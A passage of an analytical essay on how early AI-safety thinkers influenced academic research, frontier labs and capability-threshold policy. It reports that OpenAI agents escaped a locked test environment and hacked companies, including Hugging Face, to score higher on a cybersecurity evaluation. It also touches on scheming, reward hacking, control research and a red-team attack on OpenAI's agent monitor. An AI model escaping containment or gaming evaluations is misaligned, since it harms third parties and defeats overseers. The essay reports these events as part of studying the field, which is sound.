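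*Concrete Problems* may be the clearest example of a paper that set the direction of the field's technical work. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe it as the paper that turned Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's philosophical worries into a technical agenda. Its five problems were harmful side effects, reward hacking (a system gaming its own measure of success), scalable oversight, safe exploration, and robustness when conditions differ from those in training. Roytburg and Miller trace side effects to Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that makes paperclips at the expense of everything else, and reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive goal-seeking. But machine-learning researchers were already studying what happens when conditions change after training, so the paper partly gathered existing work under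 a new heading.

Interpretability research tries to explain how a trained model turns its inputs into outputs. Its mechanistic branch studies a network's internal components to find what each one does. The broader subject began in ordinary machine learning, where by 2013 researchers were producing images of what the layers of an image-recognition network respond to. Chris Olah and colleagues developed the mechanistic branch at Google, then at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Olah also co-wrote *Concrete Problems*, but interpretability is not one of its five problems.

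The early movers' influence on this topic is disputed. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic work "misguided" and blamed the tastes of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Some researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with text, complain that newcomers to mechanistic work keep rediscovering methods their own field already had. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, and Sarah Wiegreffe gave a mundane reason why academics join in anyway: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients." If they are fair, these three accounts suggest that a small group with money has strongly influenced the largest safety topic at the conferences. Google DeepMind has since cut back some of its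 own mechanistic work, so universities may be training many students in a subject that one of its main sponsors is moving away from.

Adversarial robustness means keeping a model reliable when someone deliberately feeds it misleading input. In the standard example, a model misidentifies an image after a change too small for a person to notice. Researchers at Google and several universities reported this in 2013 as a curious property of neural networks. Computer security researchers had by then been studying attacks on spam filters for about a decade, and neither group was motivated much by fear of catastrophe.

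Early AI safety researchers knew that robustness research had not begun with them. A compiler of the *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, which lists research on the safety of transformative AI, thought well of Hendrycks's robustness papers but called them "very borderline" for inclusion, suspecting they would exist even if nobody cared about transformative AI. Within a few years, safety organisers were trying to make that concern a motive for such research. The *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* grouped robustness and monitoring under the name "ML Safety" and offered $50,000 for the best papers, plus another $50,000 for authors who explained how their research bore on existential risk. The organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine-learning conference to discuss such risk explicitly. The second prize rewarded people for describing their work differently, and it is hard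 to tell how many also changed what they worked on.

Before the chatbot boom, academic growth was strongest in the subjects with the deepest roots in ordinary machine learning. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, a study by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, mapped papers on robustness, interpretability and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be as well as how to meet it. The study found three clusters on robustness and two on each of the other subjects. According to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, robustness and interpretability had grown much faster than reward learning. Of the three, reward learning is the closest to learning from human feedback, which now has the second-largest count. The most likely reason learning from human feedback caught up is that companies found it made chatbots useful.

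| Line of research | Papers, 2019–2026 | Where it began |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 | Ordinary machine learning; labs developed the mechanistic branch |
| Learning from human feedback (as "alignment training") | 457 | Labs, with early movers among the authors; older roots in ordinary machine learning |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 | Ordinary machine learning and computer security |
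| Scalable oversight | 164 | Early movers, many of them working in labs |

In a crude sort of all 17 topics, about a third to three-fifths of safety papers at these conferences address the early movers' questions, depending on how much interpretability research one credits to them. Alignment training, scalable oversight and six smaller topics closely tied to the early movers or the organisations they built, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and research on scheming, make up 33% (759 papers). Interpretability makes up another 28%. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) and safeguards, which come more from computer security, make up 34%.

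That range probably overstates the early builders' influence. The classifier's safety category is based on their idea of the subject, so the total excludes research on fairness or ordinary reliability. Many papers on alignment training may also have more to do with pleasing users than with keeping control of powerful systems, and the abstract often doesn't show which aim the researchers had. Topic counts also can't show whether anyone would have invented these methods without the early builders.

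### What the conferences left out

MIRI's own research programme has barely entered the conference literature. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of how an idealised reasoner should make decisions, accounts for 27 of the 2,328 papers. Typical problems include how an agent should reason about a world that contains it, and whether its goals would survive if it rewrote its own code. This work seldom includes the experiments or benchmark scores that machine-learning reviewers like to see, and its authors have often published on internet forums. MIRI's vocabulary is much more widely used than its mathematics. For example, a researcher can use the word "corrigibility" in a paper about language models without using any of the formal work behind it.

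Forecasting made even less headway, with eight papers under "Strategy and forecasting." It is a central activity of the safety community, partly because the case for working on safety depends on much more capable AI arriving fairly soon. Policy and governance has 26 papers, but governance researchers would not normally send their work to a machine-learning conference, so that number is a poor measure of academic interest.

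Some newer topics are just as rare. Control, which aims to limit the damage an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm, has nine papers. Model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave to study them, have five. Both topics are only a few years old, and much of the work on them appears in preprints and blog posts. Each paper also gets only one label, so a control paper about monitoring might be labeled "monitoring". These are likelier explanations for the low counts than a lack of interest from academics.

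### Who defines safety

All these numbers would change under another definition of safety. A dedicated nonprofit that looks central under a narrow definition can be invisible under a broad one. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *How we define AI safety tools* counts any research that aims to make AI systems do their job in real-world conditions with few adverse side effects. Its *Still a drop in the bucket* lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of research by that standard.

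In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider the simplest definition of the field, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They find it appealing but at odds with how people in the field talk. For instance, some describe their goal as averting catastrophes from future systems. The simple definition would include a university researcher who studies biased hiring software, even though she might never have met anyone who would call her a safety researcher.

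In *Field Building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues give a sociological account of where the narrower usage came from. They argue that several overlapping communities interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority) merged into one "epistemic community" with its own values and ways of producing knowledge. Four activities sustain it: web forums and career advice, forecasting, research, and prize competitions. Because its members have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations, Ahmed and colleagues expect it to keep shaping debate about AI far more than its size would suggest.

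This is the "shaped" position from the opening of the debate, but held by people who regard the influence with some suspicion. Their account explains well how the community holds together, but it does not establish how many of the new academic authors belong to it. The conference count suggests that most have no formal tie. Formal ties may be the wrong thing to look for, though, because the first page of a paper would not show the kind of involvement that Ahmed and colleagues describe. Their imaginary student reads *Superintelligence* with a campus group, takes a job at a technology company and follows safety forums in the evenings.

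Other critics want to change what "safety" covers. In a 2023 *Science* article, the philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, argued against a narrowly technical approach. Lazar summarises the case in *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, saying that the risks of a technical system depend on the social system around it. At a Stanford workshop that November, he said that deep technical work needed to be combined with an equally good understanding of incentives and power.

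Some people oppose widening the term. Mike Solana, a vice president at the venture capital firm Founders Fund, told Semafor in *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that it was absurd to use one word both for threats to human civilisation and for who appears in generated pictures. Solana often criticises content moderation, and his complaint was partly political. But some people worried about extinction have a related practical concern. If "safety" covers every harm, a university can set up a large safety programme that does nothing about the risk they care about most.

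Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT drew an argument for wider participation from a technical safety result about proxy goals that he had proved with Simon Zhuang. The result applies when someone cares about several independent things but gives a machine a goal that covers only some of them. Under mild assumptions, if the machine keeps optimising, it eventually makes the person worse off without limit, because it drains value from whatever the goal leaves out.

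At the Stanford workshop, Hadfield-Menell applied the argument to several people instead of several things. In a small example, a system divides nine units of a resource among three people, and each person's welfare is the natural logarithm of what they receive. If the system counts all three, it gives each three units, for a total welfare of 3.30. If it counts only the first two, it can always raise its score by taking more from the third. With one unit left for the third person, the system's score is 2.77, and with a hundredth of a unit it is 3.01. The total welfare of all three falls from 2.77 to −1.60, and it can keep falling without limit. The system therefore makes the people its designers ignore worse off, rather than just leaving them without its benefits.

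Valenzuela and Harding report that some of the workshop audience doubted that the result applies to real systems. The result assumes that the features are independent, and the damage may never occur if what helps the first two people also helps the third. Even so, the argument is a neat example of an academic using a core safety idea to reach a conclusion that the idea's originators had not emphasised. In the accounting model, it would count as following the early direction, although it suggests a new one.

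Safety researchers have absorbed part of this criticism. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) describes a field that at first centred on alignment and neglected complex effects on society, then responded to its critics by broadening to include technical work on governance and the safety of whole systems. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment is one example from a lab. The company trains its models partly on a written list of principles, and for this experiment it polled a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans on what the principles should be. A model trained on the public's list performed as well as one trained on the company's and showed slightly less bias on a standard test. In this case critics influenced the early movers' successors, so influence did not run only from early entrants to later ones.

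### Separate literatures

In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences with 1,780 safety papers. Because safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, they started with the peer-reviewed papers collected for their earlier review and added work from 35 labs and individual researchers. They then used a language model to score each paper on how directly it engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' concerns.

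Of the papers, 95.4% did not engage substantially with the other field. Of the remaining 163, 72 acknowledged it but kept to their own agenda, 59 tried to connect the two fields, and 32 attacked the other field. Attacks came disproportionately from ethics papers, while safety papers were more likely to acknowledge the other field or try to connect the two.

The 95% figure is weak evidence of estrangement, because most technical papers don't discuss a neighbouring field at all. A paper about a faster way to train a reward model, for example, has no obvious reason to take a position on algorithmic injustice. Stronger evidence is Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's finding that both fields worked on transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, largely without using each other's results. Ethics papers concentrated on injustice and harms that had already happened, and safety papers on what more capable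 systems might do. Safety research has evidently kept its early builders' focus on the future, though half of the papers in the comparison come from the ethics field, which had different founders.

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship in 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics, drawn from 102,329 papers at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either the safety camp or the ethics camp. When Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors from the network, the figure rose to 90.7%, so much of the collaboration between the camps depends on a small group of people.

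The two fields may be less divided than that. In the same data, 51% of these repeat authors fell into a mixed category because their papers used keywords from both fields. Sorting by keyword is rough, since a word such as "transparency" can mean different things to a fairness researcher and an interpretability researcher. Still, many of the people entering the subject don't seem to have joined either side.

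### Distrust on both sides

David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer, a publication whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, that most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel about "someone who's trying to recruit you to their religion". She said safety is now a "super, super hot topic" among students. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years.

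Some of the suspicion came from where safety researchers chose to publish. LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writings, carries serious alignment research alongside speculation on many other subjects. Krueger wrote there that some of its more confident claims, such as that advanced AIs will be "rational agents", led established academics to think its users didn't know enough to recognise their own ignorance. This may help explain the poor showing of agent foundations, which starts from idealised rational agents.

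Safety researchers had several reasons to avoid academic publishing. The fastest conferences take about three months to review a paper, which Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, likened to three years in other fields. People who expect transformative AI within a couple of years don't want to spend months on formatting and rebuttals. Researchers also told Krueger that they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, or that they didn't know how to write a machine-learning paper.

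This independence also weakens scrutiny. Transformer cites a group of researchers who compared studies of "scheming" AI with the ape-language research of the 1970s, in which scientists who badly wanted to find language in chimpanzees read too much into the animals' behaviour. The researchers took the risk of scheming seriously and wanted better evidence for it. They noted that a small, close-knit circle had written most of the papers claiming to find it.

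*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* makes a complaint in the other direction, that academics often present results from models more than a year old as if they described the current state of AI. Academics frequently can't do better, because the newest models are closed and training one takes far more computing power than a university can buy.

The conference count partly weakens the charge of insularity. MATS is funded by the same circle of donors as many other safety organisations, but it leads more papers at these conferences than any other organisation on the list, so its researchers do submit their work to outside reviewers. 84% of the 2026 safety papers have no detected link to the dedicated organisations. If those organisations suffer from groupthink, it would affect most academic authors only to the extent that these authors take their research questions from them.

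### Who cites whom

Nobody appears to have published a citation study that tests whether the newcomers draw on the early movers' work. Roytburg and Miller used co-authorship instead because citations are a noisy sign of intellectual influence, and the researchers behind the conference count suggest citation networks only as future work. A good way to test this would be to count how many of the 804 unlinked papers from 2026 cite *Concrete Problems* or MIRI's work, then read a sample of those to see how many build on what they cite.

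Citation studies show that the companies have a large influence on the field. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from between January 2020 and March 2025, 795 from six American universities and 383 from five companies. Yet Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received far more citations for this work than any of the six universities. In generative AI research as a whole, company papers averaged about 78 citations each and university papers about 22, after adjusting for shared authorship.

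The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on alignment and on testing models before release, while academics had come to do almost all the work on bias. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes problems that arise when models are used, such as persuasion, misinformation or medical advice. Strauss and colleagues attribute the companies' choices to commercial incentives. Those choices also match the early movers' interests fairly well, and the data can't separate the influence of those interests from that of commercial incentives.

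Industry's prominence may also shorten the time that researchers keep citing early safety papers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), which covers AI research in general, reports that industry-funded papers are cited more, cite other industry-funded work more heavily and tend to cite recent sources. If safety research follows the same pattern, citations to a founding paper from 2016 will decline faster than Newman's model predicts, even while people keep working on the problems it set out. University researchers would then encounter the early movers' questions mainly through the companies where Christiano, Amodei and Olah did much of their best-known work.

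## Did the early movers keep their influence inside the frontier labs?

Christiano, Amodei and Olah could pursue their own research questions at these companies without any say in how fast the companies trained models or when they released them. Early movers have sought influence over such decisions by founding or joining labs, by developing ideas that lab leaders might act on, and, least successfully, by holding formal power over the labs.

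### Founders and staff

Shane Legg was worried about AI before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. In 2011, he told LessWrong readers that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", narrowly ahead of an engineered pathogen. People around MIRI also helped DeepMind raise money. Yudkowsky introduced the company to Thiel, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another MIRI donor, was an early backer.

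OpenAI's founders included nobody from MIRI or FHI, but Sam Altman, its future chief executive, knew their arguments. In two blog posts early in 2015, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably "the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" and praised Bostrom's book. He thanked Dario Amodei, MIRI director Luke Muehlhauser and Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy for reading drafts.

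Two years later the ties were much closer. According to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Amodei and Christiano, then OpenAI researchers, also advised Open Philanthropy on technical matters and shared a house with Karnofsky, its executive director. Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

Anthropic came directly out of this group. The Amodeis were among the OpenAI staff who left to found it. Tallinn led its first large funding round, and Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, took part. Karnofsky joined the staff in 2025. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) traces the company to his work on AI's risks from 2016 onwards and to a belief that one careful developer could reduce the danger from the whole industry.

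Early movers therefore helped start all three labs, with the largest role at Anthropic and the smallest at OpenAI. All three have since hired many people who came for other reasons and taken money from investors who expect a return. The early movers' role in starting the labs does not establish whether the founders' concerns still mattered after these changes, and the most severe test of that has been at OpenAI.

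### A seat on OpenAI's board

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. Karnofsky would join the board and, with one other director, oversee the lab's safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy said the case for the grant depended more on this partnership than on what the money would buy. It reasoned that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any organisation devoted only to reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, policy analysis and high-quality basic research.

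In October 2017, Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years, an eighth of what it gave OpenAI (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, 2017). Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, calculated that the OpenAI grant exceeded all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. He doubted that the money mattered much to OpenAI and concluded that the lab's real gain was a safety funder's endorsement.

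A more sympathetic comment in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* supports part of this. According to the comment, Altman welcomed Open Philanthropy's involvement but was not offering a board seat to secure its money. If so, Open Philanthropy did not bring OpenAI into existence, which answers one charge against it. But it would also have had little leverage, since OpenAI could have managed without the money.

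Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board did matter at first. When Elon Musk left the board in early 2018, OpenAI listed four remaining directors: Karnofsky, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Open Philanthropy had planned to ask during the grant whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. According to another comment in the forum discussion, Karnofsky pressed the other leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but it is hard to isolate any one director's influence on a board. He left in 2021, the year Anthropic was founded.

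The real test of the board's power came on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Four of the six directors voted to remove him: Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, and two outside directors with ties to the early movers. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy before moving to CSET, and Tasha McCauley had sat on the board of an effective altruism charity.

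OpenAI's nonprofit still controlled its business, so the directors had the legal right to fire Altman, but they had almost no other support. Microsoft, which supplied much of the company's money and computing power, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened in a letter to leave, and Sutskever himself signed it. Many of the employees had been expecting to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

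Accounts differ on how much safety had to do with Altman's dismissal, so the outcome was not clearly a case of safety losing to money. A law firm's review for the new board attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner later said that Altman had repeatedly misled the directors, including about the company's safety processes. The old board also explained its decision very badly, and might have kept more of the staff on its side if it had said more. Still, the episode shows that a legal right to dismiss a chief executive gives a board little power when the employees and the main investor can take the company's work elsewhere.

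DeepMind's founders had already tried, less publicly, to secure formal control and failed. After Google bought the company in 2014, they spent years asking for a legal structure that would keep very powerful AI out of the hands of a single corporation. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned them down. Anthropic instead set up a trust whose members hold no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. Christiano was one of the first trustees. Such a trust could face the same trouble as OpenAI's board if staff and investors united against it.

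### The Superalignment promise

Four months before the board crisis, OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to work out within four years how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Sutskever led it with Jan Leike, an alignment researcher who came from DeepMind. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had "secured to date", spread over the four years.

The promise was less generous than it sounded because it covered a fifth of only the computing power the company already held. If a company's computing power quadruples every year, that amount falls to 5% of the total after one year and about 1.3% after two. The promise was still remarkable, because the company could have used all its computers for products and labs rarely attached a number to their safety work.

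The team lasted less than a year. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that the team had struggled for computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Days later Fortune reported, citing several unnamed people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never provided the promised share of computing power and had repeatedly rejected the team's requests.

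OpenAI published no timetable for the promise, and nobody outside the company could check whether it was being kept. The promise also depended on Sutskever's standing, which the board crisis had ruined. The case fits the claim that early movers lose influence over a lab as it grows. But Leike went straight to Anthropic to continue the same research, so some of the influence that early movers lost at OpenAI moved to a competitor.

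### The ideas return

In 2026, the people who ran the labs were much more receptive to arguments that had failed to prevail in a boardroom in 2023. On 28 July, employees of frontier labs published "Pacing the Frontier", a one-sentence request for the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,134 signatures that day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and 1,324 on 2 August (Willison, 2026). According to SmarterX, the signers included Amodei, Legg, Sutskever and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

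OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. In a statement that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI said that AI might at some point speed up its own development so much that the world would need to pace it. The company offered to help build the means of slowing down but did not agree to slow down.

A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had broken out of a locked test environment. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes how they hacked at least two companies, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. The disclosure must have helped the letter find signers. But the letter was about a different risk, AI automating AI research, which had worried people at MIRI for two decades.

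In September, Amodei went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work could keep up. He proposed that every frontier lab give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, that companies in democracies agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access, without waiting for competitors.

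Altman promised the same on the day the essay appeared, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he also said pacing had been a major subject inside OpenAI for weeks. Elon Musk agreed, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and suggested that companies could keep new capabilities from the public instead.

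Some of this slowed the companies down. Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training, and Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks followed on 30 November. Both were sacrifices, but Anthropic announced its delay only after completing its share offering, so the delay did not put that money at risk. Amodei's September essay was bolder in that respect, because he published it while the company was preparing to sell shares.

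### Evaluators inside the building

METR, the nonprofit that the September essay names as a suitable evaluator, already knew the labs well. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside AI developers might go rogue. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part, months before the Hugging Face incident.

After that incident, OpenAI let three outsiders work on its premises for six days. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), they were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety nonprofit founded in 2021. Cotra had worked at Open Philanthropy, where she wrote a well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive. OpenAI brought in people who had spent years thinking about AI systems that pursue goals nobody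 gave them, whereas a company would usually call in a security firm after an ordinary security failure.

RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of the report on the incident and removed unpublished data, though the outside researchers said their main conclusions remained. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR afterwards asked for much deeper access in future investigations, with investigators able to rerun the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour.

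Editorial control then became the main dispute over the new commitments. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish their key findings "without editorial control". But the Reuters article *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information.

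METR eventually got better terms at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They had no access to customer data, privileged legal material or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need the company's approval to publish.

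The first large test of such access came on 5 November, from an assessment that was separate from the embedding and had begun before it. Over 11 weeks, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. It found that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

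METR agreed with its host that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also contradicted Anthropic on an important point, calling it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Cotra, speaking for herself, was less cautious. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes her as saying that the threshold for a "dramatic acceleration" seemed to have been crossed already.

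Outsiders can't check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that this made METR's work harder to verify. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. The second reason is fair on safety grounds, but it also coincides with the company's interest, and readers can't tell which redactions it applies to.

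Still, the arrangement is stronger than the Superalignment promise because METR can at least tell the public if Anthropic withholds something important. METR takes no payment from the labs, but it accepts free use of their models and depends on them for access, which they could withdraw.

### What made the companies act

One explanation for what happened at the labs in 2026 is that safety people and ideas were already in place when the labs needed them. The other is that a frightening incident, and the pressure from lawmakers and lawyers that soon followed, left the companies little choice.

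The people who made the decisions mostly cite events. Altman said the Hugging Face breach was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally". Amodei, who heads the lab closest to the early movers, says he changed his mind because of the same incident and because AI progress had accelerated sharply since the summer, as AI took over more of the work of building AI. He also says that proposals to pause in 2023 "made little sense", because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. The best-known of those proposals came from the Future of Life Institute, one of the early movers' own organisations. Amodei had heard the early movers' case for slowing down and rejected it, and he attributes his change of mind to what has happened since.

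But panic alone doesn't explain the timing. METR's pilot with four companies began in February. In June, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Amodei called for compulsory testing by qualified third parties for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks and for automated research, with a government agency able to block dangerous models. He was responding partly to the disruption that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had caused in cybersecurity. McCandlish says that Anthropic started studying its research speed earlier in the year because it expected progress to accelerate.

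Pressure from employees also mattered. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes OpenAI as rethinking its safety strategies in response to fears among employees and others. This is how staff might be expected to influence a lab. In November 2023, by contrast, nearly all of OpenAI's staff backed the chief executive.

It is harder to judge whether liability and politics were motives. A growing number of American lawmakers wanted new rules, and both companies were preparing to go public, which gives any company a reason to look well governed. None of the executives quoted here named lawsuits or regulation as a motive, but they would have had little reason to mention either.

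The incident probably determined when the companies acted, and the earlier work probably shaped much of what they did. Any company whose software had broken into other companies would have stopped to fix it. Far fewer would have had a nonprofit that could examine the agents' reasoning within weeks, or would have let it publish a finding that their risk report understated the problem. Early movers deserve less credit for the general idea of putting inspectors inside companies. Amodei cites bank supervision as the precedent, and Anthropic chose a business owned by the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator.

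### Absorbed, or effective from within

A harsher interpretation is that the labs absorbed the early movers and used them for the labs' own aims. On this view, safety researchers gave the companies talent and a good name, which the companies used to build powerful AI sooner. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's plan to set an example requires it to race towards superintelligence, which makes others race too. He considers the standard it sets "woefully inadequate" and thinks the promise of employee-like access has not fully held up in practice.

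Anthropic's conduct gives this view some support. The company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier while its chief executive called for slowing down. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that in September it declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. It had also loosened its policy on capability thresholds. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released a model under its third level of safeguards without first defining the fourth in the detail it had promised. A spokesperson called the original 2023 policy outdated.

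The counterargument is that insiders changed what the labs did, sometimes at the expense of business. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees then urged their companies to hold similar limits, although both companies were reportedly negotiating to accept the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. Surveillance and weapons were never the early movers' central concern, but Anthropic did give up business on principle.

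Amodei also thinks one lab's conduct spreads to others through recruiting. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He has an obvious stake in believing this, and a rival might change its recruiting pitch without changing much else. Altman's same-day promise on evaluators is better evidence for the theory, because OpenAI made a specific commitment that people could hold it to. OpenAI has since acted in the same spirit. METR's *Updates* records that one METR employee and one from Redwood spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, and found several new weaknesses.

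Both sides can cite Karnofsky, Christiano and Amodei as evidence. The three clearly changed what these companies worked on and what they were willing to let outsiders see, but they also helped make the companies more capable and more respectable. Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the leading company and that "being ahead also accelerates the field". Nobody has measured how much sooner dangerous systems will arrive as a result, so whether the early movers sped up the technology they feared remains unsettled.

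## How did capability thresholds travel from a nonprofit's proposal into law?

Influence on legislation is easier to trace than influence inside a company, because legislatures publish their drafts, amendments and staff analyses. Capability threshold policies are a good example to follow. In such a policy, a company commits to apply specified safeguards, or to stop, once a model shows a specified dangerous ability. A nonprofit with roots among the early movers proposed these policies in September 2023. By July 2026, three American states had laws requiring large developers to publish similar policies, but none of these laws requires a developer to stop.

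### Defining, testing and stopping

METR, then called ARC Evals, made the proposal in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). Under such a policy, a developer decides in advance which abilities would be too dangerous for its current protections, what those protections are, how it will test for early signs of danger, how it will respond, and how outsiders can check that it keeps its commitments. If a model crosses one of the limits and the developer can't improve its protections quickly, the developer pauses.

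The developer has to stop different activities depending on which protection is missing. ARC Evals gave the example of a model that could help people make biological weapons. If the developer can't prevent users from getting that help, it doesn't deploy the model, even internally. If it can't prevent thieves from copying the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), it also avoids building more models with the same ability until its security improves.

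ARC Evals hoped responsible scaling policies (RSPs) would satisfy both people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and people who thought it was too early to worry, since development would stop only where tests found danger. *RSPs are pauses done right*, a forum post from October 2023, recommended the policies as a concrete alternative to campaigning for a general pause. Both arguments rely on accurate tests, and ARC Evals warned that the science of such testing was very new.

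One threshold in version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical education, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with the potential for catastrophic damage. For these models, Anthropic promises to maintain safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Automated filters screen for dangerous content, trusted users can get exemptions, and people who find ways around the filters can earn rewards. The safeguards also include tighter security against theft of the models' weights.

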